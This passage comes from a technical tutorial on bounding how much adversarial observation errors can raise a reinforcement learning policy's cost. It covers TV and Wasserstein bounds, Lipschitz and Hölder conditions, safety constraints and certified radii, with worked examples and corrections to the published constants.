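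The penalty dominates for larger changes. On the ledge, $g(s)$ is 99 and the TV is 1 everywhere on the path, so the penalty is about two million. Achiam and colleagues did not use the penalty in their practical algorithm because it allows only very small updates when the discount factor is close to 1. They limited the average KL divergence between successive policies instead.

They call their bounds tight because both sides are zero when the two policies are identical. The coupling bound is tight in a stronger sense, since the road and ditch example attains it for every value of $d$.

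### The range of the Q-function

The derivation above used the largest range that any Q-function could have. A particular policy's Q-function may vary much less from one action to another. If its spread across actions is at most $R$ in every state, the lemma gives

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{R\,d}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the car whose sensor is occasionally wrong, the actions that a sensor error can produce differ in Q-value by 0.99 from the action it takes on a correct reading, and this bound is exact.

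Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use a quantity between the two extremes. Their value function range $\hat{V}$ is the difference between the clean policy's values in its best and worst states. An action affects the immediate cost, which varies by at most $2C$, and the next state, whose discounted value varies by at most $\gamma\hat{V}$. So $R$ is at most $2C + \gamma\hat{V}$, and

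$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma}\big(2C + \gamma\hat{V}\big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, a value function range of 10 gives a bound of $1{,}190\,d$. At $d = 0.01$ this is 11.9, compared with 100.5 for the coupling bound. If the range is 200, its largest possible value, the bound is again $20{,}000\,d$. Ying and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as that of Zhang and colleagues, using the constant with the missing factor restored.

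The range of the value function can still be much larger than the spread across actions, because states that differ greatly in value may be many steps apart. Suppose a robot is at most 50 steps from its goal and incurs a cost of 1 per step until it arrives. Its value ranges from 0 at the goal to 39.5 at 50 steps away, which gives a bound of about $4{,}110\,d$. But one step in the wrong direction adds at most two steps to the robot's path, so the Q-function varies by less than 2 across actions, and the bound based on $R$ is about $197\,d$.

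Computing either $R$ or $\hat{V}$ requires the clean policy's values in every state, including states it seldom visits. Using a trained value network to approximate these values gives an estimate instead of a proved bound, unless one can also bound the network's error. Ying and colleagues note that the range is hard to estimate, so they instead control a related measure of the worst returns during training.

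A similar bound holds for a change in the environment's dynamics, using the TV between the old and new distributions of the next state. This bound also depends on the range of the value function, so a policy whose value varies little between states has some protection against both kinds of disturbance.

### Safety costs

Many tasks have a safety cost that is separate from the reward, such as a cost of 1 for each step in which a vehicle touches an obstacle. The policy must maximize reward while keeping the expected discounted safety cost below a limit $\kappa$. An attack matters if it pushes the safety cost over this limit, even if the reward does not fall.

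*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why this can happen easily. In the problems it studies, some policies earn more reward than the best safe policy but break the limit. The best safe policy then has an expected safety cost of exactly $\kappa$, at least if it may randomise between policies at the start of an episode, so any positive cost gap is a violation.

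Their bounds apply to a policy with TV Lipschitz constant $L$ and a per-step budget $\epsilon$, so that TV is at most $L\epsilon$. Safety costs lie between 0 and $C_m$, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state in one step from $s$. If the adversary alters only the observation in $s$, the expected safety cost rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

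The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because safety costs are never negative and the Q-function's range is therefore no larger than its maximum.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the term with $p_s$ that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This advice is sensible, but following it hardly changes the bound. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_m = 1$, the expression in brackets is 100 if the agent can enter an unsafe state immediately and 99 if it cannot, because the bound includes the maximum safety cost at every later step, however far the agent is from an unsafe state.

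For an adversary that attacks at every step, write $d = L\epsilon$, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and $p$ for the largest $p_s$. Their upper limit on the total safety cost is then

$$\kappa + 2\,C_m\,d\,H\,(1 + 4\gamma d H)\,(p + \gamma H).$$

The bound follows from the inequality of Achiam and colleagues that includes the penalty for mismatched states. The proof of the bound requires only a factor of $2\gamma$, although the stated bound uses $4\gamma$. With a TV of 0.001, $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$ and $p_s = 1$ in the worst state, the bound is $\kappa + 27.9$, or $\kappa + 24.0$ with the smaller factor.

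The coupling argument gives a better bound here too. Two safety costs differ by at most $C_m$, so the total is at most

$$\kappa + \frac{C_m\,d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)},$$

which is $\kappa + 9.1$ in the same case. One way to use it is to train with a stricter limit. To guarantee a safety cost of at most 10 under attack, the clean policy would have to stay below 0.9. At a TV of 0.01, the added term is 50, and no clean policy could meet a limit of 10 with this guarantee.

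### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

For a deterministic policy, the TV distance in each state is either 0 or 1. When there are only a few discrete actions, an attack may change the action in only a few states, and the bound that averages over states can then still be useful.

With continuous actions, almost any change in the observation changes the action slightly, so TV can easily be 1 in every state. The coupling bound is then the trivial bound $2/(1-\gamma)$.

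This bound cannot be tightened without assuming more than bounded costs, because some bounded costs reach it. Suppose an action costs $-1$ if it equals the clean policy's action exactly and 1 otherwise. Then shifting the action at every step, even by a tiny amount, raises the discounted cost by 200. Realistic costs seldom behave like this, but a TV bound must cover this case because it assumes only that costs are bounded.

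Adding noise to the actions reduces TV, but the amount needed is impractical. If an attack shifts the action by 0.05, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 2 to bring TV down to 0.01, and about 20 to bring it down to 0.001. For a robot whose commands lie between $-1$ and 1, the noise would usually be larger than the policy's own command. The bound would also apply only to the noisy policy, not to the deterministic one.

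A useful bound for such policies requires assuming that similar actions have similar consequences. For example, if the Q-function is Lipschitz in the action, $W_1$ can replace TV in the bound.

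## Cost bounds from Wasserstein distance

TV bounds are usually useless for deterministic policies with continuous actions, but $W_1$ can give a useful bound if the Q-function is Lipschitz in the action. The proof takes only two lines, and the harder part is checking whether the Q-function is Lipschitz and finding the constant.

### The bound

Write $W_1(s)$ for the Wasserstein distance between $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$. The performance difference lemma gives

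$$\text{cost gap} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\nu}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\nu}[Q^\pi(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)]\Big].$$

Suppose that in every state $Q^\pi(s,a)$ changes by at most $L_Q$ per unit of change in $a$. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the difference in square brackets is then at most $L_Q\, W_1(s)$, so

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\nu}}[W_1(s)] \le \frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s W_1(s).$$

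If the policy has $W_1$ constant $L_\pi$ and each observation is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, then $W_1(s)$ is at most $L_\pi \epsilon$, and

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{L_Q L_\pi\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The four factors are the size of the error, how strongly the policy reacts to it, how much that reaction affects the cost, and the effective horizon. The bound holds even when costs are unbounded, as long as the Q-function is Lipschitz.

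Maran and colleagues proved the first inequality for behaviour cloning, in which an imitator learns to copy an expert's actions. Their version averages $W_1$ over the expert's states and uses the imitator's Q-function. It applies to perturbed inputs if the attacked policy replaces the expert and the clean policy replaces the imitator. Their theorem limits only how much better the expert can be than the imitator, but the proof limits the difference in both directions, so it also covers a rise in cost.

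One could instead use the clean policy's states and the attacked policy's Q-function. The clean states are easier to sample, but the attacked Q-function may not be smooth. For example, an adversary can show a reading that is 0.1 too high on one side of a line and 0.1 too low on the other. The attacked policy then jumps at the line, and its Q-function may jump too. Using the clean policy's Q-function avoids this problem, however irregular the adversary is, but it requires the attacked policy's states. These aren't known in advance, so one usually has to take the largest $W_1$ over all states.

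A delayed sensor is one source of wrong observations. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (Liotet, Maran and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that sees the state as it was some steps ago and remembers its actions since then. From these it can compute its belief, a probability distribution over the current state. If it draws a state from the belief and acts as the undelayed policy would there, its expected loss is at most $L_Q L_\pi \sigma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ is the average distance between two states drawn independently from the belief. Liotet and colleagues also use the undelayed policy's Q-function with the delayed agent's states, and note that this function only has to be Lipschitz in the action.

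They restate the bound for Euclidean states as $2L_Q L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ times the average standard deviation of the belief. They also construct problems in which every delayed policy loses at least $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8$ times $L_Q L_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ times that average (the $\pi$ under the root is the number). For delays, then, some loss proportional to the two Lipschitz constants and the horizon is unavoidable in these problems, and the upper bound is at most about 2.5 times that loss.

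### Lipschitz decision processes

A Q-function combines costs over many steps, so its Lipschitz constant is rarely obvious. The usual approach derives it from the smoothness of a single step. A Lipschitz MDP is one in which similar states and actions have similar costs and lead to similar next states:

$$|c(s,a) - c(s',a')| \le L_c\,\big(d(s,s') + d(a,a')\big),$$

$$W_1\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid s',a')\big) \le L_p\,\big(d(s,s') + d(a,a')\big).$$

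Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved that if the policy has $W_1$ constant $L_\pi$ and $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi) < 1$, then the Q-function is Lipschitz in the state and action together, with constant

$$L_Q = \frac{L_c}{1 - \gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi)}.$$

They work with rewards and write $L_r$ for $L_c$, but changing the sign of a function does not change its Lipschitz constant.

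The proof builds up the Q-function one step at a time. With a single step to go, it is just the cost and has constant $L_c$. Now suppose that the Q-function for $n$ steps has constant $L_n$. Moving the state by one unit also moves the policy's action by up to $L_\pi$, so the value function has constant $L_n(1+L_\pi)$. One step of the environment multiplies this by $L_p$, discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, and the current cost adds $L_c$:

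$$L_{n+1} = L_c + \gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)\,L_n.$$

The constants converge if the factor in front of $L_n$ is below 1, and otherwise grow without limit. The factor $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ bounds how much the distance between two copies of the agent can grow in one step. For the constants to converge, discounting must reduce the weight of later steps faster than this bound allows the distance to grow.

Inserting the constant into the cost bound gives

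$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{L_c L_\pi\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)}.$$

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combined constant to compare an optimal policy with a network trained to copy another policy. For perturbed inputs, a smoother policy lowers the bound in two ways, because a smaller $L_\pi$ decreases the numerator and increases the denominator.

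The condition is very restrictive. If $L_p = 1$, as when an action simply adds to a position, a discount factor of 0.9 requires $L_\pi < 0.111$, and one of 0.99 requires $L_\pi < 0.0101$. With a discount factor of 0.99, if a car's position reading changes by a metre, its movement may change by at most about a centimetre. Maran and colleagues list the three ways to satisfy the condition: a discount factor well below 1, an environment in which all states move closer together under the same actions, or a policy that hardly reacts to the state. They consider all three unrealistic, and the last also leaves the agent with little control.

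The course notes *Lipschitz MDPs* (2026) show that the Q-function of an optimal policy has Lipschitz constant $L_c/(1-\gamma L_p)$ whenever $\gamma L_p < 1$, however abruptly the policy changes. The optimal value in a state is the minimum of the Q-function over actions, and taking a minimum does not increase a Lipschitz constant, so the constant does not include the factor $1+L_\pi$.

The notes apply this to a shop that orders an amount $a$ of stock each day and then sells a random amount. Each unit ordered costs 1, each unit left over costs 2, and each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and remains owed. Here $L_p = 1$ and $L_c = 1 + 5 = 6$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal Q-function has a constant of at most 60.

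The best policy for this shop orders enough to bring its stock up to a fixed level. If the shop undercounts its stock by one unit, it orders one unit too many, so $L_\pi = 1$. The condition for general policies fails, since $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, but the result for optimal policies still applies. Following an ordering error through the later days gives a tighter bound than 60. An extra unit costs 1 to buy and at most 2 per day to store, for a discounted total of at most 21. A missing unit adds at most 5 in shortage costs on the first day, and the shop then corrects the shortfall with its next order. The Q-function therefore changes by at most 21 per unit ordered.

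The Q-function can be Lipschitz even when the general condition fails, and a direct calculation may give a better Lipschitz constant (Rachelson and Lagoudakis; course notes).

Rachelson and Lagoudakis use the constant $L_Q$ to avoid testing nearby states again during learning. If the best of a few discrete actions has a Q-value $\Delta Q$ higher than the second best in state $s$, it remains best within a radius of $\Delta Q/(2L_Q)$, by the same argument as for the robust radius. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state therefore keeps the same action in $s$ under any observation error smaller than this radius.

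### A worked example

A system at position $x$ on a line moves to $x + u$ at each step. The policy sets $u$ to $-0.5$ times the observed position, the cost per step is $\min(|x|, 1)$, the discount factor is 0.9 and the system starts at 0. An adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.1. With correct observations, the position stays at 0 and the cost is zero. The total discounted cost cannot exceed 10.

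This is a Lipschitz MDP with $L_p = 1$ and $L_c = 1$, and the policy has $L_\pi = 0.5$. The general condition fails because $0.9 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. But with correct readings, the next position is

$$x + u = x - 0.5x = 0.5x,$$

so two copies of the system that start a metre apart are half a metre apart after one step. The general formula adds the difference in actions to the difference in positions, as though the policy pushed the copies apart. In fact the policy steers both copies back towards 0, and its larger correction for the more distant copy brings them closer together.

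The direct calculation follows the closed loop, meaning the environment and the policy together. The value function is

$$V^\pi(x) = \sum_{t \ge 0} 0.9^t \min(0.5^t|x|,\, 1),$$

and its steepest slope is $\sum_t 0.45^t = 1/0.55 \approx 1.818$. An action affects only the next position, so the Q-function changes by at most $L_Q = 0.9 \times 1.818 \approx 1.636$ per unit of $u$. A reading error of 0.1 shifts the action by at most 0.05. Hence

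$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{1.636 \times 0.05}{0.1} \approx 0.818.$$

An adversary can reach this bound with a constant error. If every reading is 0.1 too low, the next position is $0.5x + 0.05$. Starting from 0, the position after $t$ steps is $0.1(1 - 0.5^t)$, and the total cost is

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} 0.9^t \times 0.1\,(1 - 0.5^t) = 0.1\left(10 - \frac{1}{0.55}\right) \approx 0.818.$$

For comparison, TV gives nothing for the deterministic policy, but adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the action makes it informative. A shift of 0.05 then has a TV of 0.197, and as costs lie between 0 and 1, the coupling bound is

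$$\frac{0.197}{0.1 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.197)} \approx 7.1.$$

The $W_1$ bound for the noisy policy is still 0.818, because the distance between two copies of the system that receive the same noise still halves at every step. The TV bound is almost nine times as large because it allows for problems in which the effect of one different action can never be undone.

A longer horizon widens the difference. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the same direct calculation gives a bound of 9.8 out of a possible 100, and the constant error again attains it. This bound grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, because the system corrects each error within a few steps and $L_Q$ hardly changes. The general TV bounds grow with the square of the horizon when TV is small.

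The calculation works for any policy whose closed loop multiplies the distance between two states by at most $\kappa$ per step, provided $\gamma\kappa < 1$. If the cost under the policy changes by at most $\ell$ per unit of distance between states, the value function has Lipschitz constant $\ell/(1-\gamma\kappa)$. $L_Q$ then follows from how much an action changes the current cost and the next state. In the example, $\kappa$ is 0.5 where the general formula uses 1.5. Saleh and colleagues also state their smoothness assumptions for the closed loop rather than for the environment and the policy separately. For a simulated or real robot, however, one would have to prove that the bound $\kappa$ holds in every state, and a policy that corrects errors in most states may amplify them in a few.

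### Using the clean policy's states

Clean runs provide both the clean policy's Q-function and its states, but using the two together is unsafe without further assumptions, as the earlier example of the robot beside a ledge shows. *Augmented Bayesian Policy Search* (Kallel, Basu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the resulting error for deterministic policies in a Lipschitz MDP, provided both policies are Lipschitz with constant $L_\pi$. The bound therefore covers a constant sensor bias but not an adversary whose errors jump from one state to the next.

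Their bound is the largest difference between the two policies' actions times

$$\frac{2\gamma L_\pi L_c(1+L_\pi)}{\big(1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)^2}.$$

This cannot be right as printed, since it is zero for policies that ignore the state. Suppose an object on a line starts at $-1$ and costs its distance from 0. One policy leaves it there, and another always moves it a little to the right. At $-1$, moving right looks like an improvement, and the first policy visits no other state. The estimate from its states therefore misses the harm that the second policy does once the object has passed 0. Tracking the distance between the two agents step by step gives a valid constant,

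$$\frac{2\gamma L_p L_c(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)^2}.$$

Kallel and colleagues use the theorem only to argue that the error is small for similar policies, and that conclusion survives the correction.

### When small errors grow

The general condition fails in the worked example only because it is stricter than necessary, but Maran and colleagues give an example in which its failure matters. A state $s$ between $-1$ and 1 moves to $L_p s$ at the next step, and stays at $-1$ or 1 once it gets there. The reward is $s$, and there is only one action, so the policy has no effect.

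If $L_p = 1.15$, two states near 0 move apart by 15% per step. With $\gamma = 0.75$, discounting outweighs this growth, since $0.75 \times 1.15 = 0.8625 < 1$. The value function's slope at 0 is $1/(1-0.8625) \approx 7.27$. This equals the constant of Rachelson and Lagoudakis, so no better formula in terms of $L_p$, $L_c$, $L_\pi$ and $\gamma$ can hold for all problems. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the product is 1.035 and the slope at 0 is infinite, so the value function, though still continuous, is no longer Lipschitz.

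They add actions to this example to prove that no bound proportional to the expected $W_1$ can hold for all Lipschitz problems. In their proof, one policy always does nothing and the other always pushes by the same small amount. As the push shrinks, the ratio of lost reward to $W_1$ grows without limit. Neither policy depends on the state, so an observation error could not turn one into the other, but a small change to the example makes it apply to perturbed inputs.

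Suppose the state $s$ lies between 0 and 1, an action $a$ moves it to $\min(1, s+a)$, and each step has cost $s$, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. The policy sets $a$ to 0.15 times the reading of the state. If the state starts at 0 and the readings are correct, it stays at 0 and the total cost is 0. If an attack makes every reading $\epsilon$ too high, the next state is $1.15s + 0.15\epsilon$, so the state after $t$ steps is $\epsilon(1.15^t - 1)$ until it reaches 1. At every step, the attack shifts the action by $0.15\epsilon$ from what the policy would choose in the same state with a correct reading.

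| Observation error $\epsilon$ | $W_1$ at every step | Cost gap | Cost gap divided by $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 3.10 | 207 |
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.815 | 544 |
| 0.001 | 0.00015 | 0.173 | 1,151 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000015 | 0.033 | 2,224 |

The cost gap goes to zero as the error shrinks, but more slowly than the error, so the values in the last column have no upper limit. So no choice of $L_Q$ makes the $W_1$ bound hold for every $\epsilon$.

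Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) show that the Q-function fails to be Lipschitz in many typical domains. The robot at the edge of a cliff is a simple example, since its Q-function jumps there. Gottesman and colleagues propose a coarser definition of smoothness that applies more widely and gives much tighter bounds on Q-functions.

### Hölder continuity

For Lipschitz MDPs, Maran and colleagues replace the Lipschitz condition by a weaker one. A function $f$ is Hölder continuous with exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, if

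$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,d(x,y)^\alpha.$$

An exponent of 1 gives Lipschitz continuity. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has exponent $1/2$. It is infinitely steep at 0, but a small change in input still produces a small change in output.

They prove that if the MDP and the policy are Lipschitz and the sets of states and actions have finite diameters, the Q-function is Hölder continuous for every exponent below

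$$\bar\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{-\log\gamma}{\log\big(L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)}\right\}.$$

(If $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ is at most 1, the Lipschitz condition already holds.) The constant is

$$L_{Q,\alpha} = \frac{L_c\,\big(\mathrm{diam}(S) + \mathrm{diam}(A)\big)^{1-\alpha}}{1 - \gamma\big(L_p(1+L_\pi)\big)^\alpha}.$$

The proof repeats the step-by-step construction of the Q-function, except that each step multiplies the constant by $(L_p(1+L_\pi))^\alpha$. This factor is below $1/\gamma$ whenever $\alpha$ is small enough.

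One can see where the critical exponent comes from by timing how fast an error grows. If each step multiplies a small error $\delta$ by $\Lambda = L_p(1+L_\pi)$, it reaches a size of about 1 after $T = \log(1/\delta)/\log\Lambda$ steps. By then, discounting has reduced later costs by a factor of

$$\gamma^T = \delta^{-\log\gamma/\log\Lambda},$$

which is $\delta^{\bar\alpha}$. The harm from a small error is therefore about $\delta^{\bar\alpha}$, multiplied by the cost of being far off course for the rest of the horizon.

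For $L_p = 1.15$, $L_\pi = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula gives $\bar\alpha = 0.105/0.140 \approx 0.754$, although the paper prints 0.72. The perturbed-input version has the same exponent, because $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ is again 1.15. With this exponent, a tenfold smaller error should eventually reduce the cost gap by a factor of $10^{0.754} \approx 5.7$. The successive reduction factors in the table are 3.8, 4.7 and 5.2.

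The corresponding bound for perturbed inputs is

$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{L_{Q,\alpha}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\nu}}\big[W_1(s)^\alpha\big].$$

Like the Lipschitz bound, this bound uses the clean policy's Q-function, so only the clean policy has to be smooth. Maran and colleagues prove that no exponent above $\bar\alpha$ works for every Lipschitz problem.

The constant makes the bound much weaker than the exponent suggests. As $\alpha$ approaches $\bar\alpha$, the denominator of $L_{Q,\alpha}$ approaches zero, so one has to choose an exponent below $\bar\alpha$. For the system in the table with actions between 0 and 0.2 and an error of 0.0001, an exponent of 0.5 gives a bound of about 1.2. The best exponent, about 0.65, gives 0.54, while the true gap is 0.033. With an error of 0.01, an exponent of 0.5 gives a bound above the largest possible cost, which is 10.

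The critical exponent shrinks as the horizon grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is only 0.072 for the same system, so a tenfold more accurate sensor lowers the bound on the cost gap by just 15%. Like the general condition, the exponent can also be overly conservative. In the worked example, the closed loop halves every error and the Q-function is Lipschitz, yet $L_p(1+L_\pi)$ is 1.5 and the formula gives an exponent of 0.26. Maran and colleagues add that the constants $L_p$ and $L_\pi$, and therefore the exponent, are usually unknown.

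### Noise in the actions

The third result of Maran and colleagues needs no assumption about the smoothness of the environment. It concerns noise injection, a practice in imitation learning in which the expert's actions receive random noise before they take effect. For perturbed inputs, suppose that the agent always adds independent noise $\eta$ to the policy's action. What matters is then the average

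$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Q(s, a+\eta)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the noisy clean policy's Q-function. Even if $Q$ jumps, $\bar Q$ cannot. Changing $a$ by a small amount only shifts the distribution of $a + \eta$, and if the noise is spread out, the old and new distributions overlap almost completely.

Let $L_\ell$ be the largest TV between the noise and a shifted copy of itself, per unit of shift. $\bar Q$ then changes by at most $L_\ell$ times the range of $Q$ per unit of $a$. With $Q_{\max}$ for the largest absolute value of $Q$, the range is at most $2Q_{\max}$, and

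$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{2L_\ell\, Q_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[W_1(s)\big].$$

The average is over the states that the noisy agent visits under attack. $W_1(s)$ is the distance between the action distributions before the noise is added, so it can be small for a deterministic policy.

For one-dimensional noise whose density has a single peak, $L_\ell$ is at most the height of the peak. (Maran and colleagues state twice this value because they omit the factor of one half in TV at that point.) Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a peak of about $0.4/\sigma$. Maran and colleagues use the slightly larger value $0.5/\sigma$, which follows from Pinsker's inequality and also covers several dimensions.

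This result can also be derived from TV. Drawing the two noiseless actions from their best coupling and adding noise to each shows that the TV between the noisy policies is at most $L_\ell\,W_1(s)$. The bound is therefore a TV bound and has the same weakness. In the worked example with a noise level of 0.1, it gives $2 \times 5 \times 10 \times 0.05/0.1 = 50$, although the cost can never exceed 10. The coupling bound starts from the same TV and is much tighter at 7.1, but both are well above the deterministic policy's true worst case of 0.818.

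The bound does not include any performance lost to the noise itself, because it compares the attacked agent with a clean agent that is equally noisy. Maran and colleagues measured this loss for policies trained with three algorithms on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. They ran each policy with Gaussian noise of increasing size. In at least seven of the nine cases, performance did not drop significantly even when the standard deviation was close to half the width of the action range.

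They explain this by saying that the noise has mean zero and is independent from step to step, so its effect does not accumulate. That is plausible if the policy corrects errors, but a closed loop that amplifies errors by 15% per step also amplifies the effects of noise. Noise also raises the cost of a stable system that would otherwise be exactly on target. In the worked example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the clean agent's cost from 0 to about 0.8, as much as the worst attack does without noise.

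### A certificate for deterministic policies

Noise in the environment can smooth the Q-function as well, which is how Wu and colleagues obtain a certificate for deterministic policies. They assume that costs are Lipschitz and lie between 0 and $C$, and that transitions are smooth in TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a),\, p(\cdot \mid s',a')\big) \le L_P\,\big(d(s,s') + d(a,a')\big).$$

Changing the action by one unit then changes the current cost by at most $L_c$ and the distribution of the next state by at most $L_P$ in TV. The values of next states range over at most $C/(1-\gamma)$. So $L_Q$ is at most $L_c + \gamma C L_P/(1-\gamma)$, and

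$$\text{cost gap} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(L_c + \frac{\gamma\,C L_P}{1-\gamma}\right) L_\pi\,\epsilon.$$

The argument uses only the range of the value function, not its slope, so it needs no condition like $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi) < 1$, and $L_Q$ does not depend on how smooth the policy is. The constant therefore also holds for the attacked policy's Q-function, even if the adversary is irregular. Wu and colleagues combine this Q-function with the clean policy's states.

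As published, the theorem allows the policy's local Lipschitz constant to be taken at any state, so one state where the policy is flat would be enough to certify the whole policy. The proof requires the largest local constant over all states. The proof also drops a factor of two when it replaces a sum of absolute differences with TV, but the theorem's constant is still correct because costs are never negative.

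The main restriction is the assumption on transitions. If the dynamics are deterministic, $L_P$ is infinite unless nearby states and actions lead to exactly the same next state. In the worked example, the next position is exactly $x+u$, so the certificate gives no useful bound, even though a direct calculation gives the exact worst case.

Suppose random gusts with a standard deviation of 1 also move the position at every step. Then $L_P$ is about 0.4, $L_Q$ is at most $1 + 9 \times 0.4 = 4.6$, and the certificate bounds the cost gap by 2.3. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the limit on $L_Q$ rises to 36.9 and the bound on the cost gap rises to about 18, which is above the largest possible cost of 10. The certificate is therefore most useful for systems so noisy that a small action error has little effect on where they end up. The second term grows with the square of the horizon,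 as the TV bounds do.

Wu and colleagues test their deterministic policies on a simulated hopper, two-legged walker and humanoid. In the simulator, the current state and action fully determine the next state, so the certificate does not apply to any of these robots.

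## Certificates for actions and for whole episodes

Certificates based on Lipschitz constants require smooth transitions, which many simulators lack. Other certificates require almost no assumptions about the environment. They either bound the outputs of the agent's network or add random noise to the observation and use the statistics of that noise.

A certificate is a proved bound on how much a policy's action or cost can change under every perturbation within a budget. It has to specify:

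- the policy, including any noise that it adds to its observations
- the set of permitted perturbations
- the quantity it bounds, such as a probability of success or an expected cost
- the confidence level, if the bound relies on sampled episodes

For example, one might certify with 95% confidence that a policy that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every observation reaches its goal with probability at least 0.78 against every adversary with an episode budget of 0.1. If one repeated the whole procedure many times, including the sampling, at most 5% of the resulting bounds would be false.

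### Step-wise and episode certificates

A step-wise certificate guarantees that no permitted observation changes the agent's action in a given state. Convex relaxations and robust radii provide such certificates. An episode certificate bounds the expected cost of the whole episode, or the probability of some outcome, even if individual actions change.

If a step-wise certificate holds in every state that the clean policy can reach, the attacked agent behaves exactly like the clean one, so the cost gap is zero.

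This guarantee is void if the certificate fails at even one step. Suppose it holds at every step of a 1,000-step episode except the first. The adversary may change the first action and bring the agent into states that the clean policy never visits and that nobody has checked. The only bound left on the episode's cost is the largest possible cost. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection to the step-wise certificates of Zhang and colleagues. If the certificate fails independently with probability 0.001 at each step, 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one failure.

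Like TV bounds, step-wise certificates are also of little use for deterministic policies with continuous actions.

### Worst-case Q-values

An agent still has to act when a step-wise certificate fails, so *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) uses the bounds to choose the action. The method starts from a network that estimates the Q-function for a few discrete actions. For each action, it uses a linear relaxation of the network's ReLU units to compute an upper bound on the estimated cost over all states within $\epsilon$ of the observation, a set that includes the true state. The agent then takes the action with the lowest upper bound.

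Suppose a car's sensor shows an obstacle 2 metres ahead, but the reading may be wrong by up to 1 metre. The network estimates that driving on has a cost of 1 if the obstacle is 2 metres away and 10 if it is 1 metre away. For swerving, the estimates are 3 and 4. Both costs fall with distance, so within the possible range they are highest at 1 metre. An ordinary agent compares the costs at the measured distance of 2 metres and drives on, because 1 is less than 3. The agent of Everett and colleagues compares the highest possible cost of each action and swerves, because 4 is less than 10.

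They allow a separate error limit for each coordinate, since positions, angles and torques differ in scale and sensor error. In simulated pedestrian avoidance, pole balancing and Pong, their agent performed better under noise and attacks than the ordinary one.

As Kumar and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the cost, so it doesn't help if the network underestimates the cost of swerving. It also doesn't account for later attacks, because the Q-function assumes that the agent acts on correct observations from the next step onwards.

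### Certified radii from smoothed Q-functions

Smoothing means adding random noise to the observation before the network processes it. (Some certificates for robot models mask parts of the input instead.) Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, smooth the Q-function. At each step, their agent adds many different draws of Gaussian noise $\Delta$, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, to the observation and averages the network's Q-values:

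$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\Delta\big[Q(s+\Delta, a)\big].$$

It takes the action with the best average. Rescale the averages so that 0 is the worst value the network can output and 1 the best, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the results for the best and second-best actions. The action then stays the same under every error with a Euclidean length below the certified radius,

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\Big),$$

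where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The proof uses the fact that if a function has values between 0 and 1, and $q$ is its average over Gaussian noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, however irregular the original function is. Dividing the gap between the two best scores by twice their Lipschitz constant then gives the formula, as it does for the robust radius.

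With $\sigma = 0.2$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$, the radius is 0.052. More noise makes the averages smoother, but it also tends to bring them closer together, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the task and the network.

The rescaling requires the range of the network's outputs, which nobody knows in advance. CROP estimates it from a large set of states and clips any output outside it. An unnecessarily wide range makes the radius smaller. If the range in the example were ten times as wide around the same midpoint, $q_1$ would be 0.52 and the radius would shrink to 0.005.

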